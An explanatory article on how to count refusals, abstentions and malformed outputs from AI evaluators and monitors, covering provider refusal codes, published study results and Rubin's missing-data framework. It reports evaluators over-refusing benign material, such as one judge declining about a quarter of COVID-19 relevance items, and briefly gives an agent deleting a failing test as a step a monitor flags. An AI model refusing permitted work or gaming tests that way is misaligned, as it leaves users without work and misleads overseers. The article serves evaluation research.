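# Accounting for refusals and abstentions when scoring AI evaluators

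## What does it mean for an AI evaluator to return no verdict?

An AI evaluator is a language model that judges, grades or monitors the output of another model, called the evaluated model. A large test can produce far more responses than a team of people could read. An AI evaluator can judge them cheaply, and it agrees with human raters often enough to be useful. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) states that AI evaluators have replaced human annotators in much of AI evaluation.

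The evaluator receives an instruction and the material to check, and it returns a verdict, which is one label from a small fixed set. Sometimes there is no verdict because the evaluator declines the task, a filter blocks the request or the reply is unreadable. Whoever computes the results must then decide how to count the item.

AI evaluators include graders, harm classifiers and monitors. A grader of test answers might compare the evaluated model's answer to a chemistry question with a reference solution and return "correct" or "incorrect". A harm classifier reads a request, such as a question about making a toxic gas, and the evaluated model's response, and returns "harmful" or "harmless". A monitor reads the actions of an agent, a model that runs commands and edits files on its own. If the agent was asked to repair a failing program and deleted the test that exposed the failure, the monitor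 should label that step "suspicious". Below, an evaluator flags an item when it returns "harmful" or "suspicious" and clears it when it returns the other label.

### Four ways a call can end

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges (their word for evaluators) on 880 items to find out whether a judge's verdict changes with the wording of its instruction. They classified every call as a verdict, a refusal or malformed output. Their judges had no way to answer "cannot tell", because the only permitted labels were YES and NO, the numbers one to five, or A and B. Other evaluations permit such an answer, which adds abstention as a fourth outcome.

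A verdict is any output that maps to a permitted label, whether the label is right or wrong. Refusals and abstentions both leave an item without a verdict. A refusal occurs when the evaluator, or its provider's filter, declines to process the item. An abstention occurs when the evaluator uses a permitted option such as "cannot tell", or when its confidence falls below a threshold the operator set. In the threshold case, the evaluator has produced a label but the operator has withheld it, so an analyst with good logs can still look it up.

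Malformed output is a completed response that yields no permitted label, such as a rating of 3.5 on a scale of whole numbers, or an essay that never reaches a decision. Bellibatlu and colleagues keep the raw text of these responses and never round them to the nearest label. Responses that hit a length limit before reaching a label also count as malformed. The study gave every judge the same generous limit of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) because a tight limit would cut off any judge that opens with a preamble.

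A missing verdict can be a refusal, an abstention or a malformed output, but analysts have good reason to log these separately. A longer limit or a stricter output format can fix malformed output, but neither will stop a filter from blocking a verdict. Treating a refusal as one more label also causes problems. On the *JudgeSense* stability score, a judge that refused every item would earn the top score of 1.0 because its responses would always agree.

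Some calls fail before reaching any of these outcomes. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* distinguishes completed responses, which include a stop reason, from failed requests, such as those that exceed a rate limit or hit a server error. In *JudgeSense*, the prepaid balance ran out partway through one task, leaving two judges with 44 and 170 of its 260 rows. Such gaps are not evidence of how an evaluator handles an item, and the remedy is to resend the request.

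### How providers signal a refusal

Most evaluators run on a provider's servers, often alongside other models. Microsoft describes a content filter that runs both the prompt and the reply through separate classification models, which look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. An evaluator's prompt contains the text it has to check, so a harmful item can trigger the filter before the evaluator processes it. When the filter is down, requests go through unfiltered, so an item the filter blocked earlier could later receive a verdict.

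Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three forms a refusal can take on a single provider's service. When safety classifiers intervene, the response has the stop reason "refusal". When the input fails a check, the service returns an error with the code 400. When the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. Other providers use different fields and terms, as documented in OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* and AWS's *MessageStopEvent*.

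| Provider | Signal of a refusal or block | Signal of a reply cut off for length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `stop_reason` is `refusal`; error 400 for some inputs | `max_tokens` or `model_context_window_exceeded` |
| OpenAI | text in a separate `refusal` field; `finish_reason` is `content_filter` | `length` |
| Google Cloud | blocked prompt: no reply at all, only a `blockReason`; blocked reply: `finishReason` is `SAFETY`, `RECITATION`, `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` or another code | `MAX_TOKENS` |
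| Microsoft | blocked prompt: error 400; blocked reply: `finish_reason` is `content_filter` | `length` |
| AWS | `stopReason` is `guardrail_intervened` or `content_filtered` | `max_tokens` |

A parser is the code that turns a response into a label. If it is written for only one row of this table, it will miss the refusals in the others. A parser that checks only for Anthropic's "refusal" will report a refusal rate of zero for every evaluator from OpenAI or Google and put their refusals in another category. To prevent this, Bellibatlu and colleagues keep all the accepted codes in one list, ignore case, and store the original code with every record. The precaution mattered in their study, where one judge declined about a quarter of the items in one task and nearly all the other judges declined none.

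Even within one provider's service, the signal is easy to miss. Anthropic's classifier refusals arrive as successful responses, so software that checks only for errors misses them, and in a batch job a refused item has the status "succeeded". Microsoft's blocked prompts arrive as errors, so a script that discards errors will discard them along with network failures. When Google blocks a prompt, it returns no reply, so code that looks only for the reply's finish reason finds nothing. One of Google's block codes, `OTHER`, can even mean that the filter blocked the prompt because of its language. OpenAI has further codes in another part of its interface, where *Cancel a response* lists `bio_policy` and `invalid_prompt` among the possible errors, next to plain server failures.

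A refusal written as ordinary text carries no code to identify it. *JudgeSense* counts only refusals that the provider flags, so its rules would class a text refusal as malformed output. A more lenient parser can do worse by recording the refusal as a verdict. If the permitted labels are YES and NO and the evaluator replies, "No, I can't help with this," a parser that takes the first matching word will record NO. Finding these cases requires examining the responses themselves, by hand or with another classifier.

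A filter can also stop a reply midway, after the label but before the explanation. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to discard any partial output, so the item counts as a refusal even though the fragment contains a label.

According to the same page, policy areas that can trigger a refusal include cyber harm and biological harm, and benign work can trigger both. Another category, "reasoning extraction", has little to do with the item being graded. These refusals usually occur when a prompt tells the model to write out its reasoning in the reply, for instance in a reasoning field before the answer. Many grading prompts include this instruction. An evaluator could therefore refuse harmless items because of how the operator phrased the instruction, and rewriting it would restore the verdicts.

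Resending a refused request to the same model usually produces another refusal, so Anthropic offers a fallback in which a different model answers it. The missing verdict is then replaced by another evaluator's, and accuracy computed over the whole set describes a mixture of two models, although each response names the model that produced it. After a fallback, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the substitute for about an hour, so a monitor that follows one long conversation can change models partway through.

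### Refusal by the evaluator and refusal by the evaluated model

Evaluated models also refuse, and in a safety test that is often the right behaviour. Suppose a user asks for working malware and the evaluated model declines. The harm classifier labels the refusal "harmless", so the item has a verdict. If the evaluated model instead writes the malware and the classifier declines to assess it, the item has no verdict and a harmful response goes unlabelled. A single "refusal rate" that pools the two cases would combine good behaviour by the evaluated model with missing verdicts from the classifier.

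Most writing on refusal concerns the evaluated model, including TAIRC's *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* (2026), which distinguishes refusal on safety grounds from abstention for lack of evidence and deferral to a human official. It also describes StrongREJECT, a harm classifier that Alexandra Souly and coauthors introduced in 2024. StrongREJECT checks whether the evaluated model refused and, if it did not, how specific and convincing the harmful information was. Such a classifier can score the evaluated model's refusal, but if the classifier itself refuses, there is no score. The essay's advice to treat an automated judge as a measuring instrument, with its own record of agreement with human reviewers, is especially important in that case.

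The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* documents how its evaluation framework, Inspect, handles refusals by the agent under test and by the grader. By default, when the agent refuses and does not retry, Inspect still scores the item, which typically earns a zero that looks the same as a real failure at the task. An operator can instead make Inspect raise an error on refusals, with separate settings for the agent and the grader. The documentation's example raises an error when the agent refuses but not when the grader does. This is a reasonable way to keep a run going, but the operator then has to check the logs for items the grader never graded.

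### A worked example

Suppose a harm classifier checks 1,000 outputs of an evaluated model. Human reviewers have also labelled all 1,000, 100 as harmful and 900 as harmless. The classifier's verdicts are scored against these human labels, called the gold labels.

| Gold label | Flagged | Cleared | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 54 | 6 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 42 | 798 | 60 | 900 |
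| Total | 96 | 804 | 100 | 1,000 |

Coverage is the share of items on which the evaluator returned a verdict. Here it is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%.

Selective accuracy is accuracy on only the items that received a verdict. The classifier was right on 54 harmful and 798 harmless outputs, so its selective accuracy is 852 / 900, or 94.7%. Selective risk, the corresponding error rate, is 5.3%. When harm is rare, these figures make any evaluator look better than it is. A classifier that labeled all of the same 900 outputs harmless without reading them would be right on 840, or 93.3%.

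Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful items that the evaluator flags. That lazy classifier would have a sensitivity of zero, which makes its failure obvious. For the classifier in the table, sensitivity is 54 / 60, or 90%, among the harmful items it answered, but only 54% among all 100 harmful outputs.

### Three quantities that a missing verdict can affect

The 100 empty cells mean different things depending on what the analyst wants to know.

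One use of an evaluator is to estimate the evaluated model's harm rate, the share of its outputs that are harmful. In the example, this rate is 10% according to the gold labels. In practice, an analyst would not have gold labels for the whole set and might divide flags by verdicts, which gives 96 / 900, or 10.7%. This estimate is close to the true rate only by luck, because the 42 false alarms offset most of the 46 harmful outputs that the evaluator did not flag. The true harm rate among the 900 answered outputs is 60 / 900, or 6.7%, so a more accurate evaluator that returned no verdict on the same outputs would have given a worse estimate.

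A researcher may also want to know how accurate the evaluator would have been if it had had to answer every item, for example to compare two evaluators as judges of harm regardless of how often each refuses. The table does not contain this figure. If a confidence threshold caused the missing verdict, the withheld label supplies it. If a filter caused it, someone would have to run the evaluator without the filter, which Microsoft allows only for customers it has approved. If the model itself declined, a new prompt might produce a label, but the prompt is part of the evaluator, and *JudgeSense* found that rewording alone can change a judge's verdicts. For some items, then, there may be no single verdict that the evaluator would have given.

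An operator with a live product has a third concern, which is how well the whole checking system performs. That system includes the evaluator, the filter in front of it and the rule for outputs without a verdict. In the example, if the rule lets those outputs through, the system stops 54 of the 100 harmful outputs and wrongly stops 42 harmless ones. If the rule blocks them, the system stops 94 harmful outputs and 102 harmless ones. If the rule sends them to human reviewers, the reviewers have to read 100 outputs, and how many harmful outputs the system stops depends partly on how well they judge the 40 harmful ones among them.

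## How often do evaluators refuse or abstain, and on what?

In published tests, the share of missing verdicts ranges from zero to more than 90%, and the same evaluator can come close to both extremes. The rate depends on the item's topic, the wording of the instruction, the provider's filters and whether the instruction permits abstention.

### Refusals on passages about COVID-19

Bellibatlu and colleagues counted refusals for each of their 25 judges on four tasks. The judge decides whether a statement is correct (factuality), rates a text from one to five (coherence), picks the passage that better fits a search query (relevance), or picks the better of two replies to a question (preference). The judge gets each item in two wordings that ask for the same decision, such as "Which passage is more relevant" and "pick the passage with higher relevance". It then gets one of the two again, unchanged,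 which shows how often it disagrees with itself on identical input.

These results come from a rebuilt benchmark. In an earlier version, the correct passage or reply always came first, so most judges got a perfect stability score by answering A every time. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew data from the earlier work and now present every pair in both orders. With 250 relevance items, two orders and two wordings, each judge receives 1,000 relevance calls, not counting repeats.

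No judge refused anything in the factuality or coherence tasks. In the relevance task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of its calls and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%. The passages in that task come from TREC-COVID, a collection of scientific articles about COVID-19. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 22 judges from other companies refused none of the same prompts. The study included no OpenAI model.

Sonnet's 1,000 calls produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed outputs, which gives a refusal rate of 24.9%, slightly above the printed 24.7%. A script that counts refusals as malformed output would report 417 format failures (41.7%), and its operator would conclude that Sonnet often cannot answer with a single letter. It is fairer to divide by the 751 calls not recorded as refusals, of which 22.4% were malformed. That is still the highest rate on this task, followed by Gemma 4 31B at 9.2%.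 Some of the 168 malformed outputs may be refusals written as ordinary text.

On the relevance task, 21 of the 25 judges produced some malformed output, but only two refused anything. An analyst who looked only at the average judge would see a formatting problem and could miss that one judge skipped a quarter of a medical collection.

The task itself was not dangerous, since the judge only had to choose between two passages. Sonnet's refusals came with the provider's refusal flag and no text, so Anthropic's filter for biological harm is a likely cause, but the experiment cannot determine whether the filter or the model refused.

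Some evaluators grade medical material without refusing. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), nine models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba graded 19,000 short answers to medical exam questions, and all nine returned a permitted label for every answer. Exam questions are probably less likely than articles about a pandemic virus to trigger a biology filter, and no Claude model took part, so the difference in refusals could come from the material, the models or both.

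### When a new wording changes whether the judge answers

A judge may refuse an item in one wording and answer it in another. Bellibatlu and colleagues call the share of pairs where this happens the refusal discordance rate, and report it separately from the share where the judge refuses both wordings. An analysis that discards refusals would miss this effect, even though the phrasing of the instruction would then determine which items receive a verdict.

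Sonnet's discordance rate can be calculated from the published counts. Its 1,000 relevance calls form 500 pairs, and 130 of those pairs contain at least one refusal. Since there were 249 refusals in total, Sonnet must have refused both wordings in 119 pairs and only one wording in the other 11. The discordance rate is therefore about 2%, while the rate of consistent refusal is 24%. Sonnet's refusals depended mostly on the passages and queries, and hardly at all on how the question was phrased.

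That result covers only mild rewording, because all the instructions were one or two short sentences that asked for a letter. A larger change, such as telling the judge to write out its reasoning, could affect refusals more.

Wording affected malformed output much more. Sonnet's malformed rate was 32.7% in one arm of the experiment and 12.2% in the other, probably because two of the five relevance instructions do not require a one-letter answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not treat Sonnet's instability on this task as evidence that it is sensitive to meaning-preserving changes in the question.

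### Comparing judges on the items they all answered

The stability score counts a malformed output as a disagreement, because the judge completed a response, but drops any pair with a refusal, because the judge never reached a decision. A judge that refuses often is therefore scored on fewer items than other judges, and its remaining items may be easier.

To check for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 187 relevance items, out of 250, that Sonnet, Opus and Haiku had all answered in both wordings. Their main measure is the judge's agreement with itself across two wordings minus its agreement when the same wording is repeated, so a negative number means rewording reduces agreement. On all available items, the estimates were −0.058 for Haiku, −0.036 for Opus and −0.158 for Sonnet.

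For the 187 shared items, the paper states that the estimates "barely move" and prints −0.008, −0.001 and +0.003. These figures make sense only as shifts from the original estimates, because as new estimates they would mean that Sonnet's loss of agreement had vanished. Sonnet's loss therefore stays at about 0.16, still the largest of the three, and the choice of items does not explain the gap between the judges.

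The shared set leaves out every item that Sonnet refused, so the check cannot show how stable Sonnet would have been on those items. The paper adds a worst-case range, but it is wide. The stability score also ignores the gold labels, so it does not indicate whether Sonnet would have judged the refused items correctly.

### What evaluators do with an option to abstain

The judges in that study had no permitted way to abstain. Sonnet still answered "UNCLEAR" to four factuality calls, and five judges gave the same answer to some coherence items. Bellibatlu and colleagues counted these replies as malformed, but the replies would have been abstentions if "UNCLEAR" had been a permitted label.

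*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tests what happens when judges have the option to abstain. The judges read a question, an image and a response, then score the response from 1 to 10. In some items, the researchers leave the response unchanged but replace the image with a black one, delete the question, do both, or swap in an unrelated question or image. A reliable judge should lower its score for these items. Other items receive harmless changes, such as small edits to the image, and their scores should stay the same.

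Many judges failed to notice the damage. GPT-5.1, for example, gave 10 out of 10 to a sum of numbers from a drawing, even though a black image had replaced the drawing. The judges may have given such scores because they had to give a number, even when they could see that the item made no sense. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with three judges and let them answer "N/A" when an item was unclear, nonsensical or impossible to assess. The table gives the share of items on which each judge abstained.

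| Change to the item | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-Critic-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image missing | 8.8% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| Question missing | 52.0% | 51.0% | 3.9% |
| Both missing | 87.3% | 95.6% | 20.1% |
| Unrelated question | 0.0% | 22.6% | 18.6% |
| Unrelated image | 4.0% | 45.1% | 9.4% |
| Harmless changes | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Averaged over the three rows with missing material, GPT-5 mini abstained on 49% of items and Qwen3-VL on 54%. LLaVA-Critic, a model trained specifically to judge, abstained on only 10%. The two general-purpose models abstained about half the time when the question was missing but rarely when the image was missing, although the researchers had written the questions to be unanswerable without the image.

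All three judges almost never abstained on harmless changes, so their abstentions were well targeted. But having the option to abstain did not make the judges more accurate on the items with missing material that they still scored. A judge should lower its score when the evidence is gone, and Lee and colleagues measure the drop as a fraction of the largest possible drop. GPT-5 mini's average drop was 22% when it had to score every item with missing material, but only 15% on the items it still scored when N/A was available. The figure fell from 38% to 18% for Qwen3-VL and from 31% to 18% for LLaVA-Critic.

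The two general-purpose models most likely abstained on items they would have marked down anyway and kept giving high scores to items where they had not noticed the problem. LLaVA-Critic abstained too rarely for this to explain its whole fall, so the new prompt must also have changed how it scored. Qwen3-VL did better with unrelated images. Its average drop on the items it still scored rose from 21% to 36%, so abstention seems to have removed some of its mistakes there.

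### Why strong clinical graders almost never abstained

In the German study, Philipp and colleagues let evaluators abstain for a narrower reason: lacking the medical expertise to decide. They took 3,800 questions from flashcards used by medical students and collected five model-written answers to each. Ten physicians and nine AI evaluators labelled the answers correct or incorrect, or abstained. The physicians divided the work, while every AI evaluator graded the whole set. A fixed output format ruled out any label outside the permitted set.

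Physicians abstained more as questions became harder, from a median of 2.7% on the easiest group to 13.7% on the hardest, though individual physicians differed widely. Seven of the nine AI evaluators abstained on at most 0.51% of answers overall, and only GPT-5 Nano showed a clear rise with difficulty, from 0.08% to 1.38%. The two small models that agreed least with the physicians abstained most, Gemma 3 4B on 6.4% of answers and Qwen3-4B on 4.2%. Qwen3-4B abstained slightly more on the easiest questions than on the hardest.

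Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini agreed most closely with the physicians and never abstained. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians rated, Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' majority label on about 12% of answers and GPT-5.4 Mini on about 16%. Each disagreement was a definite verdict, so there was no abstention to prompt a human check. Philipp and colleagues did not test whether the other evaluators' abstentions fell on likely errors. Even if they all did, many errors remained, since Gemma 3 4B disagreed with the physicians on 31% of the answers it labelled.

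The prompt may explain part of this. It described each model as a medically qualified person with experience in grading exams, then allowed it to abstain only if it lacked medical expertise. The assigned role implied that the model had this expertise, which left little reason to abstain. The physicians followed the same rule without being assigned a role, and each knew which specialties were outside their training.

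Lee and colleagues invited abstention when the item was flawed, whereas the German prompt invited it when the grader lacked something needed to judge the item. The items also differed, since the clinical questions were intact. The abstention rates, near 50% in one study and near zero in the other, are therefore weak evidence of how cautious the models are in general. An operator who wants an evaluator to abstain on doubtful items has to specify the kind of doubt and then check against gold labels that the abstentions catch errors.

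### Evaluators of harmful text

Safety tests rely on evaluators that read harmful text, but there is little evidence on how often those evaluators refuse. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) studied a related task in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*. They asked nine models to remove the toxicity from hate speech while keeping its meaning, which is a harmless request about harmful material. Refusal rates on three English datasets ranged from about 3% to 32%.

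Refusal rates depended as much on the texts as on the model. Mixtral 8×7B refused 3.7% of the texts in one dataset and 32.5% in HateXplain, which names social groups far more often. Refused texts generally had higher toxicity scores than the average for their dataset. Swear words were a weaker trigger, and only about a fifth of the refused HateXplain texts contained any.

Im and colleagues also compared each target group's share of the refusals with its share of the data. A ratio above 1 means models refused texts about that group disproportionately often. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology and 0.81 for gender and sex. Refusal rates also differed between languages.

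These figures probably overstate how often a grader would return no verdict. Im and colleagues count a completed rewrite as a refusal if it contains unrequested moral advice, whereas a grader that adds a lecture to its label has still given a verdict. Rewriting also requires the model to produce a version of the hateful message instead of only labeling it. Several of the models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, are old or small by current standards. The pattern across topics may carry over to grading better than the rates do, because a prompt filter would receive the same hateful text in both tasks.

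DataRobot's *safety_refusal* describes an evaluation tool that sends harmful prompts to an agent and has a judge label each response SAFE or UNSAFE. For some prompts, a content filter on the company's gateway rejects the judge's request with an error. The tool marks these items inconclusive instead of giving the agent a zero. This confirms that filters sometimes stop judges during safety tests, but it does not show how often.

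### Separating the causes

If refusals cluster on virology, the cause could be a biology filter, a cautious model or both. Bellibatlu and colleagues reached each judge through a single provider, so we cannot tell from their data which of these explains Sonnet's refusals. Sending the same items to the same model through a second host, with a different filter or none, would help to separate the effects of the filter from those of the model.

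Wording and permitted options are easier to study because the operator controls them. Switching between near-synonymous wordings for the same item changed whether Sonnet answered in about 2% of pairs. Adding an N/A option raised Qwen3-VL's abstention rate to 96% on items with neither a question nor an image, but this change may also have altered the scores it still gave. An operator who adds such an option should therefore count the abstentions and measure accuracy again on the items that still receive a verdict.

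## How does Rubin's missing-data framework apply to missing verdicts?

An operator who knows why an evaluator refused still has to decide whether the remaining verdicts are a fair sample of the whole set. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a trial, and pollsters have it when people skip a question. Both usually rely on a framework the statistician Donald Rubin published in 1976. It classifies missing values by what their absence depends on and gives the conditions under which an analyst can ignore the process that removed them.

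### What Rubin's paper set out

Rubin (1973) noted in a draft called *Missing at Random* that most articles on missing values assumed the gaps were "missing at random" and ignored their cause. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when ignoring the cause is justified.

Rubin starts with a list of values, U, that the analyst would like to have, such as one verdict per item. These values follow a probability distribution with an unknown parameter θ that the analyst wants to learn. If the verdicts are "harmful" or "harmless", θ could be the harm rate. A second list, M, has a 1 for each value that is present and a 0 for each that is missing. The probability of a pattern m, given the values u, is g(m | u), with its own parameter φ. Rubin calls g "the process that causes missing data". For an evaluator, g covers everything that can remove a verdict, including the model's refusals,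 the provider's filter, the abstention rule and the parser.

Rubin then defines three conditions. The missing data are "missing at random" if, given the observed values, the pattern of gaps would have been equally probable whatever the missing values were. The observed data are "observed at random" if the pattern would have been equally probable whatever the observed values were. The parameter φ is "distinct" from θ if the value of one does not restrict the value of the other.

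An analyst using likelihood or Bayesian methods can ignore the missingness process if the data are missing at random and the parameters of that process are distinct from those of the data model. Methods that compare a statistic with its sampling distribution, such as significance tests, require the data to be both missing at random and observed at random. Even then, the result generally applies only to samples with the same pattern of missing data.

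Several journals rejected Rubin's paper, he recalls in *Converting rejections into positive stimuli* (2014), before it became the field's standard reference. He adds that later authors often summarise its definitions somewhat incorrectly. The wording is ambiguous, and Bonnéry and Sedransk (2019), in *On the definition of an informative vs. an ignorable nuisance process*, count twelve possible readings of the definition of "missing at random" and use Rubin's own examples to find the right one. They also point out that the word "ignorable" came later. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) say the same of "missing completely at random" in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* Today's names come from the textbook by Roderick Little and Rubin.

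### The three cases for a single item

For an evaluator, the cases are simplest to define one item at a time. Let Y be the value that may be missing, such as whether an output is harmful. Let X be the features recorded for every item, such as its topic and language. Let M be 1 if the evaluator returned a verdict and 0 if it did not. For now, suppose the evaluator is always right when it answers, so that each verdict reveals Y.

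Verdicts are missing completely at random when neither X nor Y affects the chance of a verdict:

P(M = 1 | X, Y) = P(M = 1)

Verdicts lost to server timeouts are missing completely at random if the timeouts hit requests regardless of their content. The answered items are then a random sample of all items, and the analyst loses only precision. If timeouts hit long items more often, the verdicts are not missing completely at random.

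Verdicts are missing at random when the chance of a verdict may vary with X but, among items with the same X, does not vary with Y:

P(M = 1 | X, Y) = P(M = 1 | X)

Verdicts are missing at random if, for example, a filter blocks half of all biology items, harmful and harmless alike, and the log records the topic. The name is misleading because such refusals can be very systematic. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper on a Brazilian Portuguese language model, describes a judge that refused to score two of the six safety items in a test, whatever the evaluated model had replied, so the refusals depended only on the item.

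Verdicts are missing not at random when the chance of a verdict depends on Y even among items with the same X. This happens if a filter blocks biology outputs that contain workable instructions for a weapon and lets the others through, and nobody has labelled which outputs contain them.

Authors differ on where to draw the line between "missing completely at random" and "missing at random". *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) treats features such as topic as fixed background, so refusals that depend only on topic would count as missing completely at random. Seaman and colleagues record the name "covariate-dependent" for this usage. Readers who see "completely at random" in a paper should check whether it allows refusal to vary with recorded features.

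### How recorded features change the case

Which of these cases a pattern of refusals falls into depends on what the analyst has recorded. The harm classifier described earlier gave no verdict on 40 of 100 harmful outputs and 60 of 900 harmless ones. Suppose that all its verdicts were correct and that the outputs divide by topic as follows.

| Topic | Harmful, answered | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused | Harmless, refused |
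|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Other | 20 | 780 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 840 | 40 | 60 |

If the log omits the topic, these verdicts are missing not at random, because the classifier refused 40% of harmful outputs and only 6.7% of harmless ones. They are missing at random once the log includes the topic, because the classifier refused half of the harmful biology outputs and half of the harmless biology outputs, and answered everything else.

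Knowing the topic also lets the analyst correct the harm rate. Among the answered biology outputs, 40% were harmful. Applying that rate to all 200 biology outputs gives 80 harmful ones, and the 20 from other topics bring the total to 100 out of 1,000, which matches the true harm rate of 10%. An analyst who didn't know the topic would divide the 60 harmful answered outputs by all 900 answered outputs and report 6.7%.

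Language can have the same effect. If a filter blocks a third of the outputs in one language regardless of content, and harm is more common in that language, the verdicts are missing at random if the log records language and missing not at random if it doesn't.

The features in X have to be coarse enough that every group of items contains some verdicts. If a filter reads only the text, keeping the full text of every item makes verdicts missing at random, which is the second case. But each text usually appears once, so a refused text has no answered copy to stand in for it. The underlying condition, which statisticians call positivity, is that every kind of item must have some chance of receiving a verdict. The Portuguese test failed this condition even with six items, because two of them never received a score for any evaluated model, so the safety average described only the other four.

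### How the target changes the case

So far, the missing value has been whether an output is harmful. If human reviewers have labelled every output, the harm rate is already known, and the verdicts are used to measure the evaluator's accuracy. Y is then whether the evaluator's verdict on an item is right, or would have been right if it had given one.

Verdicts that are missing not at random when we estimate the harm rate can be missing at random when we estimate accuracy, because the human label is then included in X, the recorded features. Suppose the classifier refuses harmful outputs more often than harmless ones and the log has no topic field. The verdicts are missing not at random for the harm rate. For accuracy, they are missing at random if the classifier would have been right as often on the harmful outputs it refused as on the harmful ones it answered, and likewise for harmless outputs.

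The change can also go the other way. An evaluator might abstain on outputs that are hard to judge and label the easy ones correctly. If harm is equally common among hard and easy outputs on the same topic, the verdicts are missing at random for the harm rate but not for accuracy, because the evaluator would have made more mistakes on the hard outputs. In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) argue that accuracy scores are missing at random by design if X is the whole input and the test data are new to the evaluator, though they also require positivity.

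### Why an ignorable process drops out of the calculation

The biology outputs show why an analyst can sometimes leave the refusal process out. Let p be the harm rate among biology outputs, a the chance that the classifier refuses a harmful one, and b the chance that it refuses a harmless one. The likelihood is the probability of the observed log, considered as a function of these unknown numbers. Each kind of output contributes one factor:

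- An answered harmful output contributes p(1 − a).
- An answered harmless output contributes (1 − p)(1 − b).
- A refused output contributes pa + (1 − p)b, because it could be either.

If the verdicts are missing at random, a and b have the same value, c. The factor for a refused output becomes pc + (1 − p)c, which is just c, so p disappears. With 40 harmful, 60 harmless and 100 refused outputs, the whole likelihood is

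p⁴⁰(1 − p)⁶⁰ × c¹⁰⁰(1 − c)¹⁰⁰

The left part contains only the harm rate, p, and the right part only the refusal rate. The analyst can therefore estimate p from the left part alone, which gives 40%, without modeling the filter. If a and b differ, p stays in the factor for every refused output, so each refusal carries some information about harm.

Separating the two parts also requires distinct parameters. Suppose a provider tightens its biology filter whenever harmful biology requests become more common. Even if the filter blocked harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate within a given week, c would depend on p. The number of refusals would then be evidence about the harm rate, and an analyst who looked only at verdicts would miss that evidence.

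Galati (2018), in *A conundrum of the standard conditions for ignorability*, objects to the distinctness requirement. He imagines two statisticians who analyse the same incomplete data with the same model and the same assumptions about how the data arose, and get the same results. One analysis can satisfy Rubin's conditions while the other fails them, because distinctness concerns a larger model of data and missingness that neither statistician used to compute the estimates. Galati would require only that the real missingness process be at random. This helps operators by focusing their attention on how the evaluator actually refuses, which people can investigate.

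Confidence intervals describe what would happen over many repetitions of a test, but Rubin's original definition of "missing at random" concerns only the gaps that occurred. Seaman and colleagues call this version "realised" and call their stricter version, which covers every pattern of gaps that could have occurred, "everywhere" missing at random. They cite an exchange in which the statisticians Daniel Heitjan and Peter Diggle disagreed about a dataset with no gaps. Heitjan classed it as missing at random because there was no missing value for the pattern to depend on. Diggle did not, because the chance of a gap depended on the value that might have been lost.

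The same could happen with an evaluator that refuses to judge 1% of harmful outputs and no harmless ones. It might return a verdict on every output in a small test, but could still refuse a harmful one in the next run. An analyst who wants a likelihood-based confidence interval to hold over repeated runs should therefore ask whether the evaluator's refusals meet the stricter definition, even when the current log has few or no missing verdicts.

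### Two ways to divide the joint distribution

When verdicts may be missing not at random, the analyst needs a model of Y and M together. There are two common ways to break this joint distribution into parts. A selection model starts with how common harm is and then describes how harm affects refusal:

P(Y, M | X) = P(Y | X) × P(M | X, Y)

A pattern-mixture model starts with how common refusal is and then describes harm separately among answered and refused items:

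P(Y, M | X) = P(M | X) × P(Y | X, M)

Selection models and pattern-mixture models describe the same distribution but require different assumptions. The analyst must specify the refusal rates for harmful and harmless outputs in a selection model, and the share of refused outputs that are harmful in a pattern-mixture model. The table gives two accounts of the 200 biology outputs, each in both forms.

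| Quantity | Refusal unrelated to harm | Refusal concentrated on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Biology outputs refused | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful share of answered biology outputs | 40% | 40% |
| Harmful share of refused biology outputs | 40% | 90% |
| Refusal rate for harmful biology outputs | 50% | 69% |
| Refusal rate for harmless biology outputs | 50% | 14% |
| Harm rate over all 1,000 outputs | 10% | 15% |

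The first two rows come from the log. In a pattern-mixture model, the analyst assumes only the third row, and the others follow, which keeps the assumption clearly separate from the data. A biologist could also give an informed opinion on whether 40% or 90% is more plausible. The selection form is more natural when the analyst knows something about the filter, for instance how often it blocks harmful and harmless texts in a labelled test set.

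Rubin developed his categories for selection models, but Molenberghs, Michiels and colleagues (1998) showed in *Monotone missing data and pattern-mixture models* that they also apply to pattern-mixture models. In a pattern-mixture model, "missing at random" means that harm is as common among refused items as among answered items with the same recorded features. This claim is often easier to argue about than a claim about the probabilities of refusal.

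Some analysts use a third approach, the shared-parameter model, in which an unrecorded trait affects both Y and M. For example, an output that contains detailed laboratory instructions might be more likely both to be harmful and to trigger the filter. The analyst has to assume how the trait is distributed and how strongly it affects Y and M.

### Why the observed data cannot identify the case

The two accounts in the table predict the same log of 40 harmful verdicts, 60 harmless verdicts and 100 refusals on biology. They differ only in what the refused outputs contain. More outputs of the same kind would make the estimates of the refusal rate (50%) and the harmful share of verdicts (40%) more precise, but would not help the analyst choose between harm rates of 10% and 15%.

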